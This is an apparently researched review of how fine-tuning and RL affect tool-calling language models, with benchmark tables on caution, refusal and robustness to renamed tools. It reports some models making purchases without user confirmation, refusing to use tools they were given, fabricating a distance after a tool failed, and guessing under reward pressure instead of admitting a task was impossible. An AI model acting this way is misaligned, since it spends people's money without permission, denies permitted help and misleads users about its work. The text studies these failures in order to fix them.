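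The caution the model learned in the office didn't transfer to the shop. In the office, the base model took 94 irreversible actions without confirmation in 498 tasks, and a first fine-tuned version took none. In the shop, the base model took 7 in 547 tasks, the first fine-tuned version took 37, and the version in the table took 24. Success at buying an item fell from 75% to 32%, mostly because the fine-tuned model paid without asking. It had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before any irreversible action.

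The system prompt states the general rule in both domains, but the tool descriptions don't mark which actions are irreversible. When Kovalenko and Redchych added this information in training, along with some renamed tools, unconfirmed actions in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance. The overall success score went up while the model spent customers' money without permission, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

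### How a model learns to refuse

The first fine-tuned version also often failed to call the tools it was given. It solved 99.4% of the familiar office tasks, but its accuracy on BFCL's curated requests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. On 400 simple requests for Python functions, the base model always made a call, while the fine-tuned model made none in 374 cases. In 255 of those, it replied that it had no access to the tool it had been given.

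Kovalenko and Redchych traced this to the public data. About 780 of the conversations sampled from NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic collection, less than 4% of the 21,000 training examples, contained stock refusals, such as a statement that the assistant's abilities are limited to the tools listed. About 16% of all training examples began without a tool call, including one in the office data where the assistant answered an arithmetic question in prose. The model seems to have learned to refuse or answer directly whenever a request looks like a calculation. Tests on office tasks did not reveal the problem because every office task either needs a call or clearly has nothing to do with the tools.

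The researchers removed 1,751 public conversations with stock refusals, limited other public examples that open without a call, and dropped the arithmetic question. Accuracy on the curated requests recovered to 84.8%, but irrelevance detection was 75.0%, compared with 88.8% for the base model. Every remaining public example contained a call, so the model was not trained to decline when the available tools looked relevant but weren't. For instance, when a user asked for an external rate of return, it called a function that computes the internal rate of return.

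Two attempts to restore this judgement show how narrowly a model can learn from its examples. In the first, the researchers removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office training tasks and made a short refusal the correct answer. Irrelevance detection on BFCL's curated tasks stayed at 75.0%. The model could decline the office tasks because a familiar tool was missing, but in BFCL it has to recognise that a plausible tool doesn't do what the user wants.

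The second attempt used 1,500 examples of that second situation. The researchers gave the base model requests with tools that were on a similar topic but couldn't fulfil the request, and kept its own answers whenever it declined. Irrelevance detection rose to 89.6%, and the BFCL average reached 70.0, making this the only one of their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B to beat the base model's 68.7. In the shop, however, this version took 64 irreversible actions without confirmation, and overall success fell back to 73.9%. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that practice at deciding whether a tool fits made the model quicker to act when one did, and less likely to ask first.

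### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

One explanation for such failures is that SFT trains a model to copy particular outputs, while RL rewards any output that succeeds. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became a slogan for this explanation. In their experiments, models trained with SFT did well on the original version of a task but often failed when the instructions changed. Models whose training continued with RL did better after such changes.

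Two projects from the same year seemed to extend this to tool calls. ToolRL applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, giving separate rewards for the format, the choice of tool and the arguments. Its models generally did better than both the base models and the SFT models, though by varying amounts. Tool-N1, from NVIDIA, was stricter, rewarding a model only when its reasoning format was valid and its call entirely correct. Its 7B and 14B models beat several fine-tuned models on BFCL and API-Bank. Laskar and colleagues object that neither project systematically compared RL with a matching SFT method over a wide range of model sizes and datasets. Their own results across 36 settings support the claim that RL transfers better, but its average advantage is only 1.4 points.

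Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, argue that SFT's poor generalisation comes from the training data. One of their two tasks is Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer with "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with instructions that assigned numbers, letters or symbols to the four moves. Models trained with ordinary SFT scored 0% with every new set of labels.

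To find out why, they told the model to answer with numbers but ran a program that still accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of the puzzles, so it could still play but was ignoring the instructions. The instructions had been identical in every training example, and reading them had never lowered the loss.

The researchers remedied this by using different words for the moves in each training example. They also tried examples with written reasoning. The next table gives the success rates for their Qwen model. Each figure in the last two columns is an average over three tests.

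| Training | Familiar words | New words | Larger boards or more boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| SFT with varied words | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| SFT with both | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| RL | 90% | 67% | 27% |

Varied words fixed the problem with new instructions, and reasoning helped with harder puzzles. But the reasoning examples came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with RL on the same task, so the fourth row shows that SFT can pass on what RL has learned, not that it can replace RL. The result in the second row doesn't have this complication and still beats RL on new words. These results come from puzzles and card games, where the whole set of moves fits in one line, while a tool schema has many more details that a model could ignore.

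In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 300 multi-turn BFCL questions and tested it on ACEBench, once in the call format used for training and once in ACEBench's own format.

| Training | BFCL, multi-turn | ACEBench, familiar format | ACEBench, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
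| SFT | 16.8 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| GRPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| GRPO alternating with SFT, with written reflections | 25.8 | 25.8 | 12.0 |

SFT tied the model's skill to one format. GRPO made the model fail in that format, because it learned to write the marker that opens a call and then immediately end its turn. In ACEBench's format, which doesn't use that marker, the model kept nearly all its old ability after GRPO. None of the seven ways of training that the researchers tested on ACEBench beat the untrained model in either format. This is an extreme case, with 300 questions and such a small model, but it shows that a large gain on one benchmark can come with a loss on another under either method.

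*Tool-R0* makes the best case for RL on tool calls. It uses GRPO to train two copies of a model, one to invent requests, tools and answers, and the other to solve the resulting tasks. Without any curated examples, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average from 24.9 to 47.8, slightly more than SFT achieved with any of the four public datasets. As with SFT, the stronger model improved less. Qwen2.5-3B started at 44.0 and gained 4.5 points.

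RL may transfer better partly because it changes a model less. It trains on the model's own attempts, and Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did. In Laskar and colleagues' results, GRPO also gained less on familiar data, 9.5 points on xLAM compared with 14.1 for SFT. If this explanation is right, SFT that changes the model less should have some of the same benefit. When Lin and colleagues penalised changes to the model during SFT, it did better on new instructions, but varied wording helped more, and the penalty could lower performance on the original task.

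### What kind of training data carries over

The slogan about memorising describes SFT on narrow data quite well, but better data can prevent much of the harm. More data of the same kind is a poor substitute for better data. In Acikgoz and colleagues' comparison, training on ToolRL's 4,000 examples gave a higher average score than training on Hammer's 210,000. The datasets differ in more than size, however, and Hammer was best on Nexus Raven while ToolRL was best on API-Bank. Acikgoz and colleagues also measured how closely each dataset's text resembles the benchmarks. The self-generated tasks had the highest average similarity and the most even coverage, which may explain their small lead.

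Contrast between examples seems to matter more. He and colleagues had GPT-4o write weaker versions of the tools in their 800 original examples, along with requests that suit them. They then built pairs of training examples with the same request but different available tools. In some pairs, the first example has no suitable tool and the second has one. In others, the first has only a weak tool and the second adds a better one. The model can't get both examples in a pair right by memorising which answer goes with the request. The table shows how often two models then chose the right tool.

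| Training data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 40.5% |
| Original examples | 18.3% | 48.1% |
| One example from each pair | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| Both examples from each pair | 80.3% | 90.2% |

Besides contrast, the models in the last row had the advantage of more examples. They also learned to rank the available tools before choosing, and without this step they scored 69.4% and 83.7%. The test comes from the same GPT-4o pipeline as the training data, so it measures performance on new requests and tools but not transfer to another team's dataset.

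In another experiment, they removed the contrast by training models only on the examples that share a request or tool with the test. In many of these, the right tool was missing and the correct response was to use a weaker one or none. When the test offered the right tool, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 17.1%, less than half its score without any training. It had apparently learned an answer for each request, and its answers no longer depended much on the list of tools.

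Kovalenko and Redchych's examples of declining an unsuitable tool work on the same principle, because they teach the model to compare a request with a tool that nearly fits. The training targets were also the base model's own answers. This may have limited the damage to its other abilities, as it seems to in RL, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

Results also depend on whether the examples show what to do or what to avoid. Kovalenko and Redchych built 7,580 pairs, each with a good and a bad next step, and continued training their model with three objectives that make the bad step less likely. None of the three improved success on the harder office tasks or in the shop, where success fell to 63–71%, compared with 84% for a model given the same amount of extra training on correct examples only. One type of bad step was handling items one at a time when a single call could handle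 them all. After training with one of the objectives, success at adding several products to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

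## When tool names, schemas and feedback change

The owner of a tool such as `metal_price` may rename it, change what it calculates or take it offline temporarily. A model that learned the old version from thousands of examples could handle these changes worse than one that relies on the schema alone.

### Sixteen versions of one sandbox

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested this with a simulated service that has 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One tool finds a place's coordinates from its name, and another calculates the price of an adult ticket. The researchers replaced the real names and phone numbers with random ones so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks of one to six steps, once with full-parameter SFT and once with GRPO, and tested each version on 880 other tasks. Then they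 changed one aspect of the service at a time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the base model and for the last checkpoint of each kind of training. When a change affects only one tool, the figure is the average across the two or three tools tested.

| Change | Example | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Indirect wording | "Spatially, what's the meter gap between" two places | 20.9 | 78.3 | 74.8 |
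| Irrelevant detail | Greetings and a long story around the question | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Call format | A new keyword for the list of parameters | 31.8 | 81.6 | 92.4 |
| Synonymous name | `search_map_coordinates` becomes `lookup_location_latlong` | 27.2 | 78.5 | 90.3 |
| Random name | `get_adult_cost_by_name` becomes `Tool_r6t7` | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Old name, new meaning | `get_adult_cost_by_name` now gives only a service fee, and a new tool gives the ticket price | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
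| Result format | `location is` instead of `location:` | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Empty result | The tool returns nothing, but another tool can do the job | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Error | "This tool is unavailable now", with another tool available | 22.2 | 55.3 | 67.7 |
| Pointer to another tool | The error message names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Pointer to another value | The error message asks for `mode=3` instead of `mode=2` | 29.5 | 57.6 | 83.7 |
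| New rule | The discounted price is 0.1 times the full price, not 0.5 times | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| Shortcut | One new tool does the work of two | 28.7 | 81.0 | 90.2 |
| Reversed dependency | A tool that found a name from a phone number now finds the number from the name | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| New domain | Clinics and ambulance routes instead of places and distances | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The SFT model beat the base model in every row, often by a wide margin. RL did better still, except on reworded requests. The two format changes made little difference, but they were also tiny.

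With reversed dependencies, SFT beat the base model only at the last checkpoint. The three earlier checkpoints scored 16.9%, 13.4% and 15.1%, all below the base model's 20.2%. Accuracy then rose to 39.7% at the last checkpoint, while accuracy on unchanged tasks rose only from 81.6% to 82.3%. A developer who tracked only the unchanged tasks would have had no reason to keep training.

### A new name and a new meaning

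Giving a tool a random name and giving an old name a new meaning are the two changes that best show whether a model reads the schema or recognises the name. The next table gives accuracy for each tool, with retention (the share of its usual accuracy that the model keeps) in brackets.

| Tool changed | Base, random name | SFT, random name | Base, new meaning | SFT, new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
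| Distance | 22.50 (76.7%) | 60.23 (73.2%) | 22.84 (77.9%) | 51.59 (62.7%) |
| Coordinates | 23.18 (79.1%) | 68.41 (83.2%) | 19.09 (65.1%) | 57.05 (69.3%) |
| Adult price | 21.59 (73.6%) | 66.82 (81.2%) | 20.57 (70.2%) | 40.80 (49.6%) |

With random tool names, the SFT model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the base model for the distance tool and a larger share for the other two, so it was not clearly more fragile. Accuracy fell more when a familiar name was given a new meaning, especially for the adult price, where the SFT model lost half its accuracy. It still called the old tool 23.35% of the time, compared with 1.60% for the base model, although the description now ruled out the old use. The model has to read the description when a random name gives it no familiar word to follow, whereas a familiar name with a new meaning leads it to the wrong tool.

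When the distance tool's meaning changes, the SFT model is more fragile than the base model but still gets more than twice as many tasks right. This advantage isn't guaranteed, as an early SFT checkpoint shows. It scored 65.6% on unchanged tasks, 36 points more than the base model. When the adult-price tool's meaning changed, the checkpoint scored 21.14% and the base model 20.57%, a difference of five tasks out of 880.

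These figures understate how badly a model handles the changed tool, because many tasks don't use it. Questions about distance, for example, make up only 28.4% of the dataset.

Lv and colleagues write that SFT becomes less robust as training goes on, but their detailed results don't show a steady decline. Retention for the coordinates tool with a random name rose from 63.6% at the first checkpoint to 83.2% at the last, while retention for the distance tool with a new meaning fell from 77.8% to 62.7%.

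### Ignored feedback and invented answers

SFT most clearly harmed the model's use of feedback. Lv and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1 on how readily it abandoned a call that no longer worked. When the distance tool's error message named a replacement, the base and RL models both scored 0.99, while the SFT model scored 0.12. The base model almost always followed the advice, though it rarely finished the task correctly.

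The SFT model got between 57.7% and 58.8% of tasks right, whether the distance tool returned an empty result, a plain error, a pointer to another tool or a request for a new value. Lv and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to ignore feedback, because every tool result in its training examples confirmed that the previous call had worked.

This becomes a safety problem when a task has no solution. In one test, a necessary tool returned a fatal error and no other tool could replace it. The right response was to tell the user that the task couldn't be done. The base model did this in 12.2% of cases and the last SFT checkpoint in 0.2%. In one case, the distance tool returned a message that it was not available, but the SFT model told the user it had used the tool to calculate a distance of 10,343.2 metres. A user has no way to tell this number from a real result, and a later step in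 the workflow could treat it as real when planning a journey or setting a price.

The RL model usually noticed the error but often answered anyway. In the same situation, it acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, proposed to assume a distance of about 10,000 metres and gave that as its answer. Its reward helps to explain this:

reward = 0.8 × (answer correct) + 0.2 × (format correct)

Every training task had a solution, so a well-formatted refusal earned only 0.2. A well-formatted guess with probability g of being right earned 0.2 + 0.8g on average, so guessing never earned less than refusing. A reward for correctly recognising an impossible task would change this, but only if training included such tasks.

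### Adding disturbances to the training data

Lv and colleagues' remedy for SFT is *perturbation-augmented fine-tuning*, which replaces 30% of the clean training trajectories with altered ones. The alterations are of three kinds:

- **Unexpected feedback:** after a correct call, the tool returns something like a request to use another tool, and the reference continues with a corrected call.
- **Unsolvable tasks:** a tool returns a fatal error, and the reference ends with a refusal.
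- **Varied names:** another model rewrites the tools' names and documentation without changing what they do.

The next table shows the change in accuracy on three tests and the refusal rate on the fatal-error test. Every row except the first is for the last SFT checkpoint.

| Training | Old name, new meaning | Pointer to another tool | Reversed dependency | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −29.8% | −8.5% | −8.5% | 12.2% |
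| Ordinary SFT | −50.4% | −45.3% | −28.0% | 0.2% |
| With unexpected feedback | −30.1% | −3.2% | −27.0% | 1.7% |
| With unsolvable tasks | −38.9% | −36.5% | −31.7% | 99.2% |
| With varied names | −14.9% | −34.2% | −10.6% | 2.1% |
| With all three | −4.1% | −5.3% | −9.8% | 99.6% |

The changes in accuracy are relative, not percentage points. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on the adult-price tool fell from 82.3% to 40.8%, which is a change of −50.4% but a drop of 41.5 points. The base model's change of −29.8% is a drop of only 8.8 points. If the changes were in percentage points, the base model would have scored below zero.

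Two of the columns also don't match the detailed results. Under "reversed dependency", the figures for the base model and ordinary SFT match the detailed results for the new domain instead. The detailed results for reversed dependencies show losses of 31% for the base model and 52% for ordinary SFT. For pointers to another tool, they show average losses of about 21% and 30%, respectively. The direction of the improvement is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

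The effect on refusals is too large for such errors to explain. Each part of the remedy mostly fixed the weakness it was designed for, and only the examples with unsolvable tasks restored refusals. The model may now refuse too much, and Lv and colleagues do not report a rate of false refusals. Its performance fell only slightly on tasks where an error message names a replacement, which is some reassurance, since a model that refused after every error would have failed them. It is unclear whether the model would also refuse when the user's request lacks a necessary detail. One reason to doubt it is that Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach refusal with missing office tools, and this had no effect on BFCL.

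Lv and colleagues made the sandbox less artificial by replacing the distance tool with a live service from the Chinese map company Amap, then retrained both models and found the same patterns. But the experiments still cover only one 2024 model and read-only lookups. The 12 tools also kept the same names throughout ordinary training, just as the instructions stayed the same in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiment, so SFT on more varied tools might do less harm.

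### Are untuned models fragile too?

In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models before and after SFT in a wider range of environments. They renamed the actions, once with synonyms and once with meaningless symbols, but kept the descriptions. The table shows scores with the original names and the average score with the two sets of new names. ALFWorld simulates household chores in text, SciWorld simulates science experiments and WebShop simulates an online shop.

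| Environment | Model | Untuned: original → new names | Fine-tuned: original → new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 46.0 → 49.5 | 51.0 → 37.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma3-12B | 22.5 → 26.0 | 46.0 → 22.3 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3-8B | 60.1 → 53.0 | 86.2 → 63.3 |
| SciWorld | Gemma3-12B | 38.7 → 32.7 | 84.7 → 53.8 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-8B | 10.8 → 13.9 | 86.4 → 82.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma3-12B | 16.0 → 13.2 | 86.5 → 77.4 |

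In ALFWorld, renaming actions left both fine-tuned models below their untuned versions. When "go to" became "navigate to", a fine-tuned model kept writing "go to" even after repeated messages that the action was invalid. In WebShop, the models kept nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. The size of the gain seems to matter, since fine-tuning added only 5 points to Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld and a modest loss was enough to cancel it.

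The untuned models usually handled the changes. But in another version of WebShop, GPT-5 mini's score fell from 36.2 with the original names to 34.2 with synonyms and 1.25 with symbols.

Gu and colleagues also tried to measure a model's attachment to old names directly. They offered each action under both its old and its new name and counted how often the model used each:

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log[ (oₖ + 1) / (sₖ + 1) ] )

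Here K is the number of tasks, and oₖ and sₖ are the numbers of calls with the old name and the synonym in task k. A model with no preference scores about 1. AgentLM-13B, a LLaMA-2 model fine-tuned on agent trajectories, scored 15.50 in ALFWorld, compared with 1.23 for untuned Qwen3-14B. But a model can score about 1 and still depend heavily on the old names. For example, AgentLM-70B scored 0.93 in WebShop, where its result fell from 50.2 to 2.3 when synonyms replaced the old names and to 0 when symbols did. A model's choice when both names work apparently doesn't show whether it can manage without the old one.

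*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of Qwen2.5-3B under 22 kinds of disturbance, most of them based on problems that developers reported on GitHub. The disturbances include typing errors, duplicate tools, misleading cost labels and temporary failures such as a timeout. The last column is derived from the benchmark's reported drops.

| Version | Unchanged | All disturbances | Temporary failures only |
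|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8% | 39.0% | 37.1% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 26.7% | 2.1% |
| RL | 63.8% | 40.4% | 32.3% |
| RL on disturbed examples | 64.3% | 46.3% | 41.2% |

Here SFT made the model more fragile and also less accurate, because it had brought no gain on unchanged tasks to offset the losses. Nearly all of the extra fragility came from temporary failures, while the other disturbances hurt the SFT model about as much as the untuned one. This supports Lv and colleagues' finding that SFT on clean examples mainly weakens a model's response to feedback.

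The results in that column partly reflect the scoring, however. A model gets credit only if it makes a correct call after the failure, even after a message that it lacked authorisation. Stopping to tell the user might then be the better response. Training a model to score well on this measure could work against the refusals that Lv and colleagues wanted to restore.

Larger untuned models were also fragile. Qwen3-14B fell from 74.9% to 52.9% and OpenAI's o4-mini from 70.9% to 50.2%. Across the 21 models, misleading labels about cost and speed reduced accuracy by about 40 points on average, while typing errors and paraphrases reduced it by less than 5.

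Newer models seem to handle renamed tools well but often fail when tool results are damaged. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models as released, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on tasks with one tool call each. Average success was 97.9% on unchanged tasks, 93.0% with new tool names and 45.5% with altered tool results. Some of the altered results no longer contained enough information to answer. A human checked the 20 hardest and 20 mildest cases with missing information, and judged the answer at least partly recoverable in only 7 of the hardest but all of the mildest. The best model succeeded in only 27.8% of all cases with missing information.

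### Removing the cues that a model relies on

If only a tool's name has changed, the simplest remedy needs no training. When Zheng and colleagues wrote a readable alias beside each altered name, GPT-5.4-mini completed all 30 tasks with altered interfaces, up from 21. A developer with a fine-tuned model could also keep showing it the old name and use a small program to translate its calls. This wouldn't help if the tool now did something different.

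Function masking, the method behind *Hammer* (2024), attacks the habit in training instead, by making the names meaningless. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, point out that this leaves other shortcuts in place, such as a tool's position in the list. Their own method removes more of them and works as follows:

1. A program gives every tool and argument a neutral name, such as `function_01(arg_01)`. It does the same when the model is in use and translates the calls back.
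2. For each training example, it builds a second version with other neutral names, a different order, and an inferior copy of every tool, whose description might call it slower or deprecated.
3. Training rewards correct calls as usual, and adds a penalty if the model's choice of tool differs between the two versions.

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

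D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here q(a) is the probability that the model picks action a in the first version, and p(a) is the probability of the equivalent action in the second. In an invented example, the model's probabilities for the gold request are 0.90 for the price tool, 0.05 for the currency converter and 0.05 for no call in the first version, and 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 in the second. The penalty is then 0.60 × log(0.60/0.90) + 0.35 × log(0.35/0.05) = 0.44. It would be zero if the two sets of probabilities were the same. Function masking and perturbation-augmented fine-tuning score each example separately, so neither compares the model's choices between versions.

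Tajdini and colleagues used RL in their main experiment and tested on BFCL requests. They added typing errors, distractor tools, and cheaper or faster alternatives under new names to the tests, none of which had appeared in training.

| Training and names | Qwen2.5-3B, original | Qwen2.5-3B, disturbed | Qwen3.5-4B, original | Qwen3.5-4B, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary names | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
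| RL, ordinary names | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Same RL model, neutral names | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| RL on varied interfaces, neutral names | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same with the penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

The older Qwen2.5-3B was far more fragile than Qwen3.5-4B even before this training. On the older model, the full method scored 15.5 points higher than ordinary RL under disturbance. Neutral names, which required no retraining, account for 8.9 of those points, varied interfaces for 4.7 and the penalty for 1.9. The 1.9-point gain is small given that each method had only one training run. Some of the errors are debatable, because in a third of the disturbance scores, choosing the familiar tool counts as wrong even though the user never asks for a cheaper or faster one.

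A second experiment applied the method to AgentLM-7B, which had already had SFT on WebShop. Renaming the two actions from "search" and "click" to "find" and "press" cut its score from 78.9 to 5.5. After training with the penalty, it scored 76.0 with those synonyms. With the two original names swapped, so that each suggested the other action, it scored zero both before and after this training. Neutral names don't suggest the wrong action, and the model scored 75.7 with them even before the training, so translating the names into neutral ones would have prevented most of the loss on its own.

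The gains were less useful in longer tasks. On the airline and retail conversations of τ²-Bench, the performance of the Qwen3.5-4B model trained with the penalty dropped the least under disturbance. But the model trained with ordinary RL and ordinary names scored higher, both on the original tools and under every group of disturbances.

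## Workflows and fine-tuning tested on the same model

A few experiments apply both a workflow and fine-tuning to the same model, and some combine them.

### Search and training in 2023

Qin and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind. They tested prompted models and their own fine-tuned model, ToolLLaMA, with the same two workflows. ReAct follows a single path, while DFSDT can abandon a path and try another. The table shows pass rates on single-tool requests. The last three columns come from a later version of the benchmark, in which Guo, Cheng and colleagues removed the loopholes in the original scoring.

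| System | New requests | New tools | New categories | Repaired: requests | Repaired: tools | Repaired: categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ReAct | 41.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 52.2 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| ChatGPT, DFSDT | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 67.1 | 66.2 |
| ToolLLaMA, ReAct | 25.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse on new tools and categories than on familiar ones. Comparing it with ChatGPT, which had no training on ToolBench, gives a rough check on whether the new tools were simply easier. On the repaired benchmark with DFSDT, ToolLLaMA's score was 74% of ChatGPT's on familiar tools, 73% on new tools and 75% on new categories. What it had learned therefore carried over almost completely within this one marketplace of APIs.

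Search helped both ChatGPT and ToolLLaMA. Under the original scoring, DFSDT added 24.6 points to ChatGPT's average over all six groups of requests and 37.7 to ToolLLaMA's. On the repaired benchmark, it added 16.4 points for ChatGPT, 12.7 for ToolLLaMA and 10.3 for GPT-4, which doesn't support the idea that training made ToolLLaMA especially good at using search.

The effect of training is harder to isolate, because Qin and colleagues did not test LLaMA-2 before fine-tuning it. The closest substitutes, the LLaMA models Vicuna and Alpaca, failed every request. Search can't help a model that can't write a valid call, so training had to come first. This is weak evidence about models released since, which can already write valid calls.

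### Three styles of reasoning, prompted and trained

In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025), Dang, Liu and colleagues tested four open models in six ways each. They had each model write its function call directly, reason freely first, or reason first by following a fixed template, and they tested each of these three approaches with both prompting and fine-tuning.

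The template has seven steps. The model identifies candidate functions, decides whether any is relevant, reads the documentation, extracts the parameter values from the request, converts their types where necessary, drafts the call and checks it. For the gold request, the extraction and conversion steps would turn "gold" into `XAU`.

The training data came from the public part of ToolACE. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini each request with its correct call and had it write the reasoning that the template would have produced. To check this reasoning, they gave it to a language model with the request but without the correct call, and kept the example only if the model produced a correct call. This left 10,830 examples. The fine-tuned models are never given the template, in training or in use.

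In the table, "direct" means no written reasoning, and each score is an average over the benchmark's categories.

| Model | Test | Prompt, direct | Prompt, free | Prompt, template | SFT, direct | SFT, free | SFT, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | BFCL v2 | 65.75 | 66.70 | 69.65 | 72.16 | 74.74 | 75.28 |
| Mistral-7B | BFCL v2 | 57.55 | 48.94 | 46.88 | 66.51 | 69.16 | 71.40 |
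| Mistral-Nemo-12B | BFCL v2 | 58.90 | 65.19 | 66.32 | 76.44 | 77.72 | 78.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | BFCL v2 | 77.33 | 62.25 | 73.28 | 78.61 | 79.46 | 79.83 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Nexus | 30.06 | 30.06 | 33.09 | 29.82 | 30.19 | 30.23 |
| Mistral-7B | Nexus | 9.05 | 22.26 | 20.80 | 21.78 | 20.55 | 23.17 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Nexus | 22.08 | 27.78 | 28.46 | 26.46 | 31.00 | 32.46 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Nexus | 38.57 | 35.38 | 40.78 | 35.72 | 35.85 | 37.05 |

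Neither benchmark supplied training examples, so both test transfer. BFCL is the easier test because Dang and colleagues reformatted the ToolACE training examples in BFCL's style. When both methods used the same style of reasoning, fine-tuning beat prompting in all 12 comparisons on BFCL but in only 7 of 12 on Nexus. With the template, the two Mistral models did better on Nexus after fine-tuning, while LLaMA and Qwen did better with prompting.

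The differences on Nexus are small. The average weights eight categories equally, although one seems to contain only 21 questions. If every question counts equally, LLaMA loses 1.7 points instead of 2.9, and Qwen loses 1.9 instead of 3.7.

The next table compares BFCL results for direct prompting and fine-tuning on the template, split by type of task to show what the models learned. The last column measures whether the model can tell when a tool is relevant and when none is (irrelevance detection).

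| Model | Curated requests | Requests from real users | Judging relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 86.35 → 84.61 | 66.37 → 63.68 | 40.40 → 75.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.17 → 81.22 | 54.60 → 59.92 | 64.27 → 70.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 86.17 → 86.78 | 72.96 → 68.54 | 12.46 → 78.31 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 88.96 → 88.70 | 70.04 → 69.22 | 70.68 → 79.24 |

Only Mistral-7B became better at writing tool calls. The other three models barely improved at this, and all three got slightly worse on real users' requests. Nearly all their improvement on BFCL came from judging better whether a tool was relevant. A developer whose users always need a tool would have gained little from this training.

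Prompting for the template had some of the same effect, raising LLaMA's relevance score to 55.36 and Mistral-Nemo's to 41.70. But prompts were less dependable, and free reasoning cut Qwen's BFCL average by 15 points. The entire drop came from the curated requests, where Qwen fell from 88.96 to 61.57, while its score on real users' requests stayed at 70. A general failure of reasoning would probably have lowered both scores. Dang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training on direct calls conflicts with the instruction to reason first.

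They blame the Nexus losses on nested calls, where one call is an argument to another, as in `convert_currency(amount=metal_price(metal="XAU"), from="USD", to="CNY")`. The public ToolACE data has few such cases. On Nexus's nested VirusTotal questions, Qwen got between 4% and 8% right when prompted and none after each kind of fine-tuning. But on the questions without nesting, Qwen still scored higher with the template as a prompt (56.17) than after fine-tuning on it (54.22), so nesting doesn't fully explain the losses.

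### A 2026 comparison on longer tasks

BFCL and Nexus score single turns, whereas *HyperTool* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares workflows and fine-tuning on tasks that allow up to 50 tool calls. It uses the MCP-Universe benchmark, which covers financial analysis, code repositories, maps and web search, with tools connected through MCP, a widely used standard.

HyperTool is designed to reduce the effort agents waste on steps that need no thought. To find the distance between two places, an ordinary agent looks up each place's coordinates in a separate call, reads each result, and copies both into a third call. With HyperTool, the model writes a short program that makes all three calls and passes the values between them, and only the distance returns to the conversation.

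The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 10,422 trajectories in this format, written by the larger model GLM-5.1. As a control, they fine-tuned both models on ordinary ReAct trajectories, using the same tasks, teacher and filters. They also ran four published workflows on the unchanged models. CodeAct and ReCode also let the model act by writing code, AgentFold condenses the history as it grows, and BrowseMaster is a program for web research.

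| Method | Weights | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Unchanged | 9.93% | 15.69% |
| ReCode | Unchanged | 15.03% | 19.60% |
| BrowseMaster | Unchanged | 18.60% | 20.91% |
| CodeAct | Unchanged | 20.92% | 25.49% |
| AgentFold | Unchanged | 21.63% | 27.13% |
| ReAct | Fine-tuned | 20.92% | 24.18% |
| HyperTool | Fine-tuned | 33.33% | 35.29% |

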